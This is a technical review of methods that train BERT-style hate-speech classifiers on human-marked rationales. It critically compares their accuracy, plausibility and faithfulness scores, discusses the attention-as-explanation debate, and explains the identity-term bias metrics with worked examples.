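The method is meant to make the model use context. People mark a word such as "gay" as 1 in some posts and 0 in others, so the model can't predict the marks well from a list of bad words. This argument is reasonable, but the model might still do fairly well by memorising which words people usually mark.

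### Supervised Rational Attention

SRA, the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, goes back to a single stage with two loss terms. It supervises one attention head, head 7 in layer 8, and uses the majority marks directly as the target, without softmax:

$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for an unmarked one, *n* is the number of tokens, and α is 10. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts that have a rationale.

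There is a mismatch in this formula. Attention weights add up to 1, but the target has a 1 for every marked word, so it adds up to the number of marked words. Attention can match it exactly only if there is a single marked word. The example has two, and the squared-error term comes out as follows for different ways of distributing attention (ignoring BERT's artificial start and end markers):

| Attention | those | [group] | people | are | vermin | Error term |
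|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| All on "vermin" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Mostly on "vermin" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Even over the marked words | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last row is the best possible result. Any attention on an unmarked word adds an error there and leaves less for the marked words. Among the marked words, squaring makes one large shortfall more costly than several small ones, so an even split is best. With *k* marked words, each should get 1/*k*, and the error term is then

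$\frac{(k-1)^2}{kn}$

which is above zero whenever *k* is greater than 1.

The leftover error does no harm in itself, since training responds to changes in the loss, not its absolute size. The even split matters more, because SRA's loss is lowest when "vermin" and "[group]" each get half of the attention, even though all three annotators marked "vermin" and only two marked "[group]". HateXplain's target gives "[group]" 0.15 at a temperature of 0.2. SRA therefore trains BERT to put more than three times as much attention on the identity term as HateXplain does, using the same annotations.

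The weights of 10 and 100 aren't comparable either, because they multiply different quantities. In the earlier post of 23 words, where everyone marks the same 5, moving from even attention to the best possible attention lowers SRA's weighted attention loss by about 0.6. It lowers HateXplain's by about 11 at a temperature of 1 and about 138 at 0.2. Going from a blind guess to a perfect prediction of the label lowers the loss by 1.1 in both. Learning the marks therefore reduces SRA's total loss less than learning the label does, but reduces HateXplain's at least ten times as much as learning the label does.

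SRA's term is nevertheless strong enough to change the attention of the supervised head. Eilertsen and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0 to 100:

| α | Correlation of attention with human marks | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.670 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.687 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.669 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.683 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.676 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.694 |

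The correlation rises steadily with α, but macro F1 varies with no clear trend. Its best value, 0.694 at α = 100, could be a real improvement or just chance variation among the eleven results.

A likely explanation is that BERT has 144 heads and SRA constrains only one of them. Training can make that head match the marks while the other 143 classify the post much as before. Zaidan and colleagues' older method for film reviews constrained the classifier's output, requiring its confidence in its answer to drop when a highlighted phrase was deleted. The SRA and HateXplain losses have no such requirement, so a classifier can satisfy the attention term without basing its decision on the marked words.

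One of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples is a post that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech. SRA moved the classifier's attention onto the words of the comparison, as intended, and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. But the classifier still put the post in the offensive class, with a probability of 60%.

### Do rationales make the classifier more accurate?

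The table gives the published results on HateXplain's three classes. AUROC measures how well the classifier's scores rank posts, regardless of the cut-off (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 | AUROC | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.843 | HateXplain's |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.851 | HateXplain's |
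| BERT with extra word-masking practice | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.854 | HateXplain's |
| Rationale prediction, all marks hidden | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.853 | HateXplain's |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.862 | HateXplain's |
| BERT, labels only (SRA with α = 0) | 0.684 | 0.671 | – | SRA's own |
| SRA | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.855 | SRA's own |

Every method that uses rationales scores higher than plain BERT. The differences in macro F1 are 0.013 for HateXplain's method, 0.025 for Masked Rationale Prediction, and 0.011 for SRA, which is compared with its own baseline. Whether these differences are improvements depends on whether the classifiers were tested on the same posts and how much the scores vary between repeated training runs.

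The models were not all tested on the same posts. Kim and colleagues used the dataset's fixed split and copied the figures for BERT and BERT-HateXplain from Mathew and colleagues, so the first five rows are presumably comparable. Eilertsen and colleagues set their results beside the older figures but used a new split, so SRA's score of 0.682 doesn't show that it is worse than BERT-HateXplain (0.687) or better than the original BERT (0.674). The fair comparison is with their own run without supervision, which scored 0.671.

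Repeated runs are also rare. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the posts and the starting weights of the output layer, which depend on a number called the seed. Eilertsen and colleagues trained SRA with five seeds and report a standard deviation of 0.010 in macro F1. Neither Mathew and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report how much their results vary across seeds. If their classifiers vary as much as SRA does, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 0.014. BERT-HateXplain's advantage of 0.013 is slightly smaller than that. Its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher, or about 15 posts in a test set of roughly 1,900.

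SRA's improvement of 0.011 is also about the size of its standard deviation. Averaging over five seeds makes the 0.682 score more reliable than one from a single run, but Eilertsen and colleagues did no significance tests. Macro F1 ranged from 0.665 to 0.685 depending on which head of layer 8 they supervised, so small technical choices affect the score as much as the rationales do.

The evidence is better for Masked Rationale Prediction. Its advantage over plain BERT is larger, and Kim and colleagues tested it against a control. Their method gives BERT extra training on the posts before it learns the labels, which might help even without rationales. To check this, they trained another BERT to fill in hidden words in the same posts, with the same settings, and then trained it on the labels. It reached a macro F1 of 0.675, compared with 0.693 for the version that predicts all the rationale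 marks and 0.699 for the one that predicts half of them. This suggests that the marks themselves helped.

But the evidence from the other two measures is less clear. The control was almost as accurate (0.700 against 0.704), and its AUROC of 0.854 was slightly higher than that of the version with all marks hidden. So more than half of the AUROC difference between plain BERT and Masked Rationale Prediction appears without any rationales. Kim and colleagues also plot test scores for different shares of hidden marks. Classification was best at 50%, the share used for their main result. If they chose 50% because of those test scores, 0.699 is a little too favourable.

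Mathew and colleagues also applied their attention target to a recurrent network, an older design that processes a post word by word. Macro F1 rose from 0.614 to 0.629, a gain similar to BERT's. On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, SRA scored 0.910 (standard deviation 0.008), compared with 0.903 without supervision.

Nearly all of these differences favor rationales, so rationales probably help a little, perhaps by one or two points of macro F1. Only Masked Rationale Prediction has a lead that would be somewhat surprising if it were due to chance, and even that needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. Nothing here suggests that attention supervision makes classification worse, so a moderation team that wants highlighted words for other reasons can expect more annotation work but no loss of accuracy.

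The improvement is much smaller than for film reviews, where rationales removed about a third of the errors. BERT learns a great deal about language in pretraining, so rationales may have less to add. HateXplain's noisy labels could also limit the gains. If two workers often put the same post in different classes, even a classifier that had learned the right reasons would fail to match many of the labels.

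### Learning from annotators' disagreement

Several later methods keep the idea of training on reasons but change what counts as a reason or how the loss compares it with the model. Muscato and colleagues replaced the majority vote with "soft" targets for both labels and marks. If two of three annotators chose "hateful" and one "offensive", the label becomes $q = (0.67, 0.33, 0)$ and the label loss becomes

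$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$

which is smallest when the classifier's probabilities match the annotators' votes. For the rationale they divide each word's average mark by the sum of the averages. In the vermin example this gives 0, 0.29, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.43. Since this target adds up to 1, attention can match it exactly, which removes the mismatch in SRA's loss. "[group]" also gets less weight than "vermin" again.

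They tried several loss functions, including squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also trained versions on all the tokens that any annotator marked and on randomly sampled tokens. Soft macro F1 in the table below compares the classifier's probabilities with the distribution of the annotators' votes, not just the majority label.

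| Version of SRA | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Soft macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, majority marks | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.634 |
| Majority labels, union of marks | 0.674 | 0.662 | 0.685 |
| Majority labels, random tokens | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| Soft labels and marks, cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Soft labels and marks, KL divergence | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.690 |

Soft training brought SRA's probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, with soft macro F1 rising from 0.634 to 0.697, but it did not improve ordinary macro F1. The closer match could help a moderator tell whether nearly everyone finds a post hateful or people disagree about it.

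The annotators' marks probably don't explain this rise, however, since about two-thirds of it also appeared in the version trained on majority labels and random tokens. The new versions may also differ from the original in which tokens they take attention from, since Muscato and colleagues found that averaging the attention from all tokens worked best on HateXplain, rather than taking it only from the start marker. A classifier trained on soft labels without any rationales would have been a helpful comparison.

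The version with random tokens also has the lowest ordinary macro F1, but this is weak evidence that BERT benefits from the right words, because the union of marks, which contains only words that people chose, did almost as badly. Differences of one or two points also mean little here, because Muscato and colleagues used one fixed seed. The first row may not even come from a new run, since their ordinary scores for the original methods match the published ones to three decimals.

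Soft labels and marks did not improve macro F1 or soft macro F1 for Masked Rationale Prediction. With the KL loss, macro F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.687 and soft macro F1 fell from 0.611 to 0.591.

### Training on moral reasons

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* adapts SRA into a method called SMRA, which uses words marked for a moral category instead of words marked for the hate label. The hope is that moral reasons carry over between cultures better than particular insults. SMRA supervises attention in the last layer and applies the extra loss term only to comments with moral content.

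The comments are the 7,000 from HateBRXplain, with new moral annotations. With BERTimbau, a BERT model for Brazilian Portuguese, macro F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.911 and accuracy from 0.9029 to 0.9114. The accompanying text gives the accuracy gain as 0.0004, but the results table gives 0.0085, which is six more correct answers on a test set of 700 comments. SRA reached 0.910 on the same collection with ordinary rationales, so there is no evidence that moral rationales improve classification more than ordinary ones.

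The weight on the attention term appears to be only 0.001, compared with 10 in SRA. At that weight, the squared error is tiny beside the label loss and is unlikely to improve classification much.

SMRA did not clearly help other models either. Multilingual BERT's accuracy rose from 0.534 to 0.541, but half the comments in the dataset are offensive, so both figures are close to chance and something probably went wrong in training. A recurrent network with SMRA scored 0.801, below a similar network without attention (0.811). SMRA did slightly better at the separate task of naming the moral categories in a comment, where BERTimbau's macro F1 rose from 0.757 to 0.772.

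### Supervising other kinds of explanation

Training can also compare human marks with explanations other than attention weights. In X-MuTeST, Rehman and colleagues estimate the importance of single words, pairs and triples by comparing the classifier's prediction for the whole post with its prediction for those words alone. They combine the result with words chosen by a large language model. They report that training on human rationales improves classification in Hindi, Telugu and English, and that also using the computed explanations to refine attention improves it further.

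Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared four kinds of explanation directly. Their loss is

$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i \log \frac{m_i}{e_i}$

where $m_i$ is the human rationale score for word *i* and $e_i$ is the model's explanation score, both scaled to add up to 1. The second term is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of scores match, and it applies only to posts labelled harmful. The explanation scores come from one of these methods:

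- Attention, averaged over the heads of the last layer.
- LIME, for which Qureshi and colleagues used only 128 altered copies of each post to keep training affordable.
- Grad×Input, which multiplies each token's vector by the gradient, a measure of how strongly the output responds to small changes in that vector. This takes a single pass back through the network.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up such responses over 15 steps as the token vectors grow from zero to their real values.

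They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for HateXplain. They used a multilingual version of RoBERTa for BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. Both datasets had two classes, harmful and not harmful.

| Explanation in the loss | HateXplain accuracy | HateXplain F1 | BullySent accuracy | BullySent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
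| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grad×Input | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attention | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The F1 of 0.84 is not comparable with Masked Rationale Prediction's 0.699 because it treats hateful and offensive posts as one class. Merging them removes the distinction that annotators find hardest and raises the score a classifier can get without any skill. About 59% of HateXplain's decided posts are hateful or offensive, so labelling every post harmful would give an F1 of about 0.75 for the harmful class.

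Qureshi and colleagues' best versions scored two points of F1 higher than their own baseline on each dataset. This gain is similar to those from the other methods and has similar problems. They tried nine values of λ for every type of explanation and kept the one that did best on the validation set. The baseline has no λ to tune, so it didn't get the same nine chances at a high score.

The LIME result also makes it unclear whether the gain comes from matching human rationales more closely. On HateXplain, LIME and attention led to the same F1 of 0.84. But after training, LIME's highlighted words still had little overlap with the human marks (at most 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match), while attention reached 0.38. If a closer match made the classifier more accurate, attention should have had the larger gain.

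## Do the highlighted words show what the classifier used?

A classifier can highlight the same words as a human annotator and still have based its label on something else. Researchers therefore score highlighted words for both plausibility (how closely they match the words that people marked) and faithfulness (how accurately they reflect what the classifier used to decide). Most studies of hate speech measure both with metrics from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for classifiers that highlight parts of a text.

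### How the scores work

Suppose annotators marked "gross and universally terrible" in the sentence "Gay people are gross and universally terrible", and a classifier gives the sentence a 0.90 probability of being toxic. The table shows scores for two possible explanations of that decision. The probabilities are invented to illustrate a classifier that reacts mostly to the word "Gay".

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
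|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | gross and universally terrible | Gay people are gross |
| Overlap with the human marks | 4/4 = 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| IOU F1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability without the highlighted words | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Probability with only the highlighted words | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

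IOU stands for "intersection over union", the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. B shares only "gross" with the human marks, and together the two cover all seven words, so the IOU is 1/7. An IOU above 0.5 counts as a match, and IOU F1 is an F1 score computed from the matches. Highlighting "universally terrible", half of the marked phrase, gives exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a match.

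Token F1 gives credit for each word. It combines precision *P*, the share of highlighted words that people marked, with recall *R*, the share of marked words that the classifier highlighted:

$\text{token F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

For B, precision and recall are both 1/4, so token F1 is 0.25. A third plausibility score, AUPRC, can be computed without choosing how many words to highlight. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for highlighting moves from the highest-scoring word to the lowest. It reaches 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one.

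The two faithfulness scores compare the classifier's probability for its chosen class before and after deleting words:

$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{whole post}) - p(\text{post without the highlighted words})$

$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{whole post}) - p(\text{highlighted words alone})$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good because it means those words alone support nearly the same decision. In B, sufficiency is negative, which means the classifier is more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole post. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret this as the rest of the post distracting the model.

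A moderator would probably prefer explanation A. But B is closer to how this classifier works, and only B would alert the moderator to the classifier's bias.

### Scores after training on rationales

The table shows the published scores on HateXplain. "Attention" and "LIME" are two ways of getting highlighted words from the same classifier.

| Classifier | Highlights from | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
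|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT-HateXplain | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | Attention | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | LIME | 0.129 | 0.501 | 0.792 | 0.483 | −0.012 |
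| SRA | Attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT's attention to match the human marks, with a very large weight on that part of the loss, but its attention then matched the marks less well than plain BERT's. Token F1 was 0.411, against 0.497 for plain BERT, and sufficiency was also worse, at 0.160 against 0.057. They note the weaker match but don't explain it.

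One possible reason is that training supervised only some of the attention heads. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024), which rebuilt the method, lists six supervised heads in the last layer as the recommended setting. If the published scores average all 12 heads in that layer, attention in the other six could have moved away from the marked words. This is a guess, but the results for the recurrent network fit it. That network has a single set of attention weights, and training on rationales raised its token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506. Its comprehensiveness hardly changed (0.278 to 0.281), and its sufficiency got slightly worse (0.001 to 0.039).

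Masked Rationale Prediction doesn't supervise attention directly. Its plausibility is about the same as plain BERT's, but its comprehensiveness is a little higher, at 0.479 against 0.447. Kim and colleagues also trained a control model to fill in hidden words instead of hidden rationale marks, and it scored only 0.401 on comprehensiveness. This is some evidence that training on the marks changed which words the classifier uses, although it comes from single runs.

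SRA's IOU F1 of 0.539 is 4.5 times that of BERT-HateXplain, but its token F1 is only 1.6 times as high. Part of the difference comes from the strict cut-off in IOU F1. For a single stretch of text, the cut-off of 0.5 overlap corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67, so an explanation just above that level gets full credit and one just below it gets none.

The number of highlighted words also affects the scores. Mathew and colleagues always take the five highest-scoring tokens, so if annotators marked only two words, the overlap can't exceed 2/5, which is too low to count as a match. SRA has a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579, which implies that it highlights about six words for every ten that people marked. Eilertsen and colleagues don't say how they choose how many words to highlight. On AUPRC, which doesn't depend on that choice, SRA scores 0.753, slightly below plain BERT's 0.778.

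SRA raised the supervised head's IOU F1 from 0.019 to 0.537 and its token F1 from 0.122 to 0.648. But plain BERT's attention has a token F1 of 0.497 in one study and 0.122 in the other, so a score for "BERT's attention" means little without knowing which heads it covers.

Human annotators would often fail the IOU test too. Muscato and colleagues report an average overlap between annotators of 0.35 on what must be HateXplain, since they print the name of the Portuguese dataset twice. SRA's task is easier in one respect, because it has to match the majority of annotators rather than any one person.

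On the two faithfulness measures, SRA has better sufficiency than plain BERT but lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.447). The difference in comprehensiveness is only about one and a half times SRA's standard deviation of 0.019, and the two classifiers were tested on different posts. It would be better to compare the supervised head with the same head without supervision, but Eilertsen and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the unsupervised head.

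The difference is much larger on the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain. LIME applied to BERTimbau, SRA's base model there, has a token F1 of 0.670 and a comprehensiveness of 0.909. SRA has a higher token F1, 0.745, but a lower comprehensiveness, 0.454. LIME seems to highlight about a quarter more words, which would probably explain only some of the gap in comprehensiveness. Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency scores support that.

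### Plausible by construction

SRA trains one attention head to match the human marks, and the plausibility scores measure nearly the same match on new posts. A high score shows that the head has learned to predict which words people mark, but not that the label depends on those words, because the other 143 heads aren't trained to match the marks.

Three results suggest that the classifier learns to mark words mostly as a side task. First, it learns the marks even when they barely affect the loss. With the weight α on the attention term at 0.05, IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.397. At that weight, perfect attention in a 23-word post with five marked words lowers the loss by about 0.003, compared with 1.1 for getting the label right. Second, the choice of head matters little. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn and got an IOU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551.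 If attention showed where a classifier finds its evidence, one would expect some heads to suit the task better than others. Third, classification barely changed, as the previous section showed.

The training results of Qureshi and colleagues support the same conclusion, since attention came much closer to the human marks than LIME's explanations did. LIME's explanations depend on how removing words affects the classifier's output, which is harder to change than the weights of a few attention heads.

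Supervision would raise plausibility whether or not it changed the classifier's decision. It could still affect the decision, because the supervised head feeds into later layers, and SRA did change the probabilities for the post that compared refugees to foxes.

Attention also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Eilertsen and colleagues give the example "That's my [slur] right there!", which annotators labelled as normal. SRA put 99% of its attention on the slur and correctly classified the post as normal. A moderator who saw the slur highlighted in this post would not learn why the classifier let it through.

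Attention that matches annotators' choices more closely is not always better. In "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", plain BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back". SRA moved 84% of the attention to "hate" and "all", the words annotators had marked, but many readers would call "Go back to where you came from" the hostile part.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) had already questioned whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if they do, words with large weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

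They tested the first expectation by comparing attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Attention did not correlate strongly with either, although the other two measures correlated well with each other. To test the second, they shuffled a trained model's attention weights among the words. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals but with nearly the same output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports in its summary of this work that many alternative weights gave similar outputs. In the example above, this would be like moving most of the attention to "people", which would be an absurd word to highlight, while the toxicity score stayed near 0.90.

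*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) challenges the assumptions behind these tests. The first assumption is that a valid explanation must agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which are imperfect measures. The second is that a valid explanation must be the only one, which is a demanding standard for hate speech because "gross" and "terrible" can each justify the same label. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the 2019 paper also found that adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones. A model's own weights may therefore contain information that the alternatives lack.

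Whether researchers can change attention without changing the answer seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method worked on classification datasets but failed to produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hate-speech detection is a classification task, so it belongs to the group where the method has worked.

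I would put more weight on the original criticism where attention supervision is concerned.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence covers weights that a model learns while being trained to predict the label. SRA's weights come partly from a separate objective to match the words annotators highlighted, so the training resembles an adversarial search with human rationales as the target. The resemblance isn't exact because Eilertsen and colleagues report that overall accuracy stayed stable, but not whether each post kept its prediction.

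### What deleting words does to the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't depend on human marks, but they require the classifier to score text that nobody would write. Deleting explanation B from the example leaves "and universally terrible". The classifier was trained on whole posts, so its output for this fragment may be somewhat arbitrary. If the toxicity score falls from 0.90 to 0.35, some of the fall may come from the missing evidence and some from the strange input, and subtracting the scores doesn't show how much comes from each.

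Deletion can also make a word look unimportant when it isn't. If the classifier uses both "gross" and "terrible" and either is enough, deleting one of them barely changes the probability. A classifier may also score a few insults with nothing around them as more hateful than any real post, which would make the sufficiency score negative even if the context wasn't distracting.

These tests probably favour LIME, because it also builds its explanations by deleting words. LIME has better sufficiency than attention in all three pairs in the table of HateXplain results. Comprehensiveness can't be larger than the probability the classifier gave before any words were deleted, so a classifier that is generally more confident can score higher with equally good explanations.

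Muscato and colleagues also calculated "soft" versions of both scores, which shrink each word's vector in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting words. This avoids broken sentences, but a shrunken vector doesn't correspond to any real word. The two versions should rank classifiers similarly if the method of removal doesn't matter, but on HateXplain the correlation between them was 0.41 for comprehensiveness and −0.46 for sufficiency. Of the ten classifiers, one version of Masked Rationale Prediction had the worst sufficiency with deletion (0.293) and the best with shrinking (0.092).

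A simple check would be to delete the same number of words at random and see how far the probability falls. Researchers could also train the classifier on some posts with missing words, so that fragments differ less from its training data.

### No method wins on every score

Muscato and colleagues compared ten combinations of method, target and loss on HateXplain. These had the best results on each explanation score:

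| Score | Best version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 | SRA, random tokens | 0.557 |
| Token F1 | SRA, soft targets with KL divergence | 0.681 |
| AUPRC | SRA, soft targets with KL divergence | 0.798 |
| Comprehensiveness | Masked Rationale Prediction, original | 0.479 |
| Sufficiency | SRA, soft targets with KL divergence | −0.033 |

SRA does best on plausibility, as one would expect from its loss, but faithfulness has no clear winner.

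They found a negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, −0.52 on HateXplain and −0.74 on the Portuguese HateBRXplain, and call it a trade-off. But a lower sufficiency score is better, so the negative correlation means that classifiers that do well on one score tend to do well on the other. The HateXplain correlation also depends on one of its ten classifiers, and becomes about +0.18 without the version of Masked Rationale Prediction that did worst on both scores. The HateBRXplain correlation stays clearly negative if any one of the strongest cases is left out.

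The score for "random" rationales, 0.557, is higher than the 0.539 for real ones. This can't show that human rationales are unnecessary until it is clear how the random words were sampled. Muscato and colleagues define the random version only as "tokens randomly sampled", and they don't say in their appendix which tokens they sampled from. They may have drawn them from the words that at least one annotator marked, which would fit their aim of capturing variation between annotators and explain how the classifier learned to match human marks at all. The human marks would be pointless if random words from anywhere in a post worked this well.

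They also asked five people to rate SRA's explanations of 40 posts from 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The raters also scored faithfulness by judging whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the prediction. But people can't see what happens inside a classifier, so the faithfulness ratings measure whether an explanation seems faithful, which is closer to plausibility.

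### Does plausibility cost accuracy?

Resck and colleagues took a different approach, changing the classifier without training its explanations. For HateXplain they dropped the offensive class, which left 13,749 hateful and normal posts. They froze most of each language model and trained only its output layer, with a second loss that compares the human rationale with random words from the same post:

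$L_{\text{rat}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r)}}{e^{s(r)} + e^{s(n_1)} + e^{s(n_2)}}$

Here *r* is a text made up of only the marked words, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are random selections of words, and *s* is the classifier's raw score for the correct class. If all three get the same score, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. If the rationale scores 2 points higher than the others, the loss falls to 0.24. The full loss is

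$L = w L_{\text{label}} + (1 - w) L_{\text{rat}}$

Resck and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose 30 values of *w* that covered the range of compromises between the two losses. They trained a classifier with each value, then compared LIME's explanations with the human marks. The table shows how the classifier with their preferred compromise differed from one trained on labels alone. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points, and a fall in sufficiency is an improvement.

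| Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| BERT-Large | −0.73 | +2.51 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The language models' explanations became slightly more plausible, and the models lost less than one point of accuracy. DistilBERT's accuracy was 84.8% at the start. About half of its explanations already had a perfect AUPRC, and the others improved by 3.3 points on average. The simple word-count model's explanations also became more plausible, but its accuracy fell far more.

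These figures are somewhat favourable because Resck and colleagues picked the compromises by hand from the test results. The training method also partly explains the better sufficiency. Their second loss trains the classifier on texts that contain only marked words, and the sufficiency test gives it texts that contain only highlighted words, so it may have become used to fragments.

The loss of accuracy seems to conflict with the small gains from attention supervision and Masked Rationale Prediction, but the frozen layers probably explain the difference. An output layer alone has few weights to adjust to fit both the labels and the rationales, whereas a fully trainable BERT can adjust millions more. The result therefore shows a trade-off only for this way of training, and a different method might avoid it.

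In a direct comparison on all three classes, BERT-HateXplain had an accuracy of 67.5%, an AUPRC of 72.0% and a comprehensiveness of 0.53. The new method had 66.5%, 73.0% and 0.40. Resck and colleagues conclude that their method improved plausibility while maintaining faithfulness, but the 0.13 drop in comprehensiveness is hard to reconcile with the claim about faithfulness, even with slightly better sufficiency.

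Jacovi and Goldberg objected in 2021 to pursuing plausibility at all, arguing that it could produce explanations that persuade people without being true. Resck and colleagues reply that they never adjust LIME to make its explanations more plausible, and that the explanations change only because the classifier does. This defence is reasonable for their method but not for SRA, which trains the same attention weights that it later presents as the explanation.

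Even among independent explanation methods, the size of the gain varies. For the same BERT-Large classifier, AUPRC rose by 2.5 points with LIME but by 8.8 points with SHAP, another post-hoc method that estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction.

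## Does training on rationales reduce identity-term bias?

Mathew and colleagues reported in 2021 that classifiers trained on HateXplain's rationales did better on all the study's bias scores than versions trained only on labels. This is weaker evidence of reduced identity-term bias than it seems, partly because the scores measure different things, and only one closely matches early classifiers' mistake of rating "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers still cite the result. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), for example, credits HateXplain with showing that rationale supervision reduces unintended bias towards targeted communities, though it adds that few studies have examined how explanations could make hate-speech classifiers fairer.

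### Which posts each score compares

An AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Borkan and colleagues' three bias scores are AUCs computed on different sets of posts. For HateXplain, "toxic" covers both hateful and offensive posts.

| Score | Toxic posts | Normal posts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier confuses toxic and normal posts about the group |
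| BPSN AUC | Not about the group | About the group | Normal posts about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC | About the group | Not about the group | Toxic posts about the group score too low |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic and the background is every post that isn't about the group. BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive".

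Suppose a classifier scores two normal posts about gay people at 0.2 and 0.6, and two toxic posts about other people at 0.5 and 0.9. The toxic post scores higher in three of the four possible toxic-normal pairs, all except 0.5 and 0.6, so the BPSN AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

Adding four more posts shows how identity-term bias affects the three scores. In the last column, the classifier adds 0.35 to the score of every post about gay people, whatever the post says about them.

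| | Original scores | With 0.35 added for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal posts about the group | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.55, 0.95 |
| Toxic posts about the group | 0.3, 0.65 | 0.65, 1.0 |
| Normal posts about others | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Toxic posts about others | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.75 | 1 |

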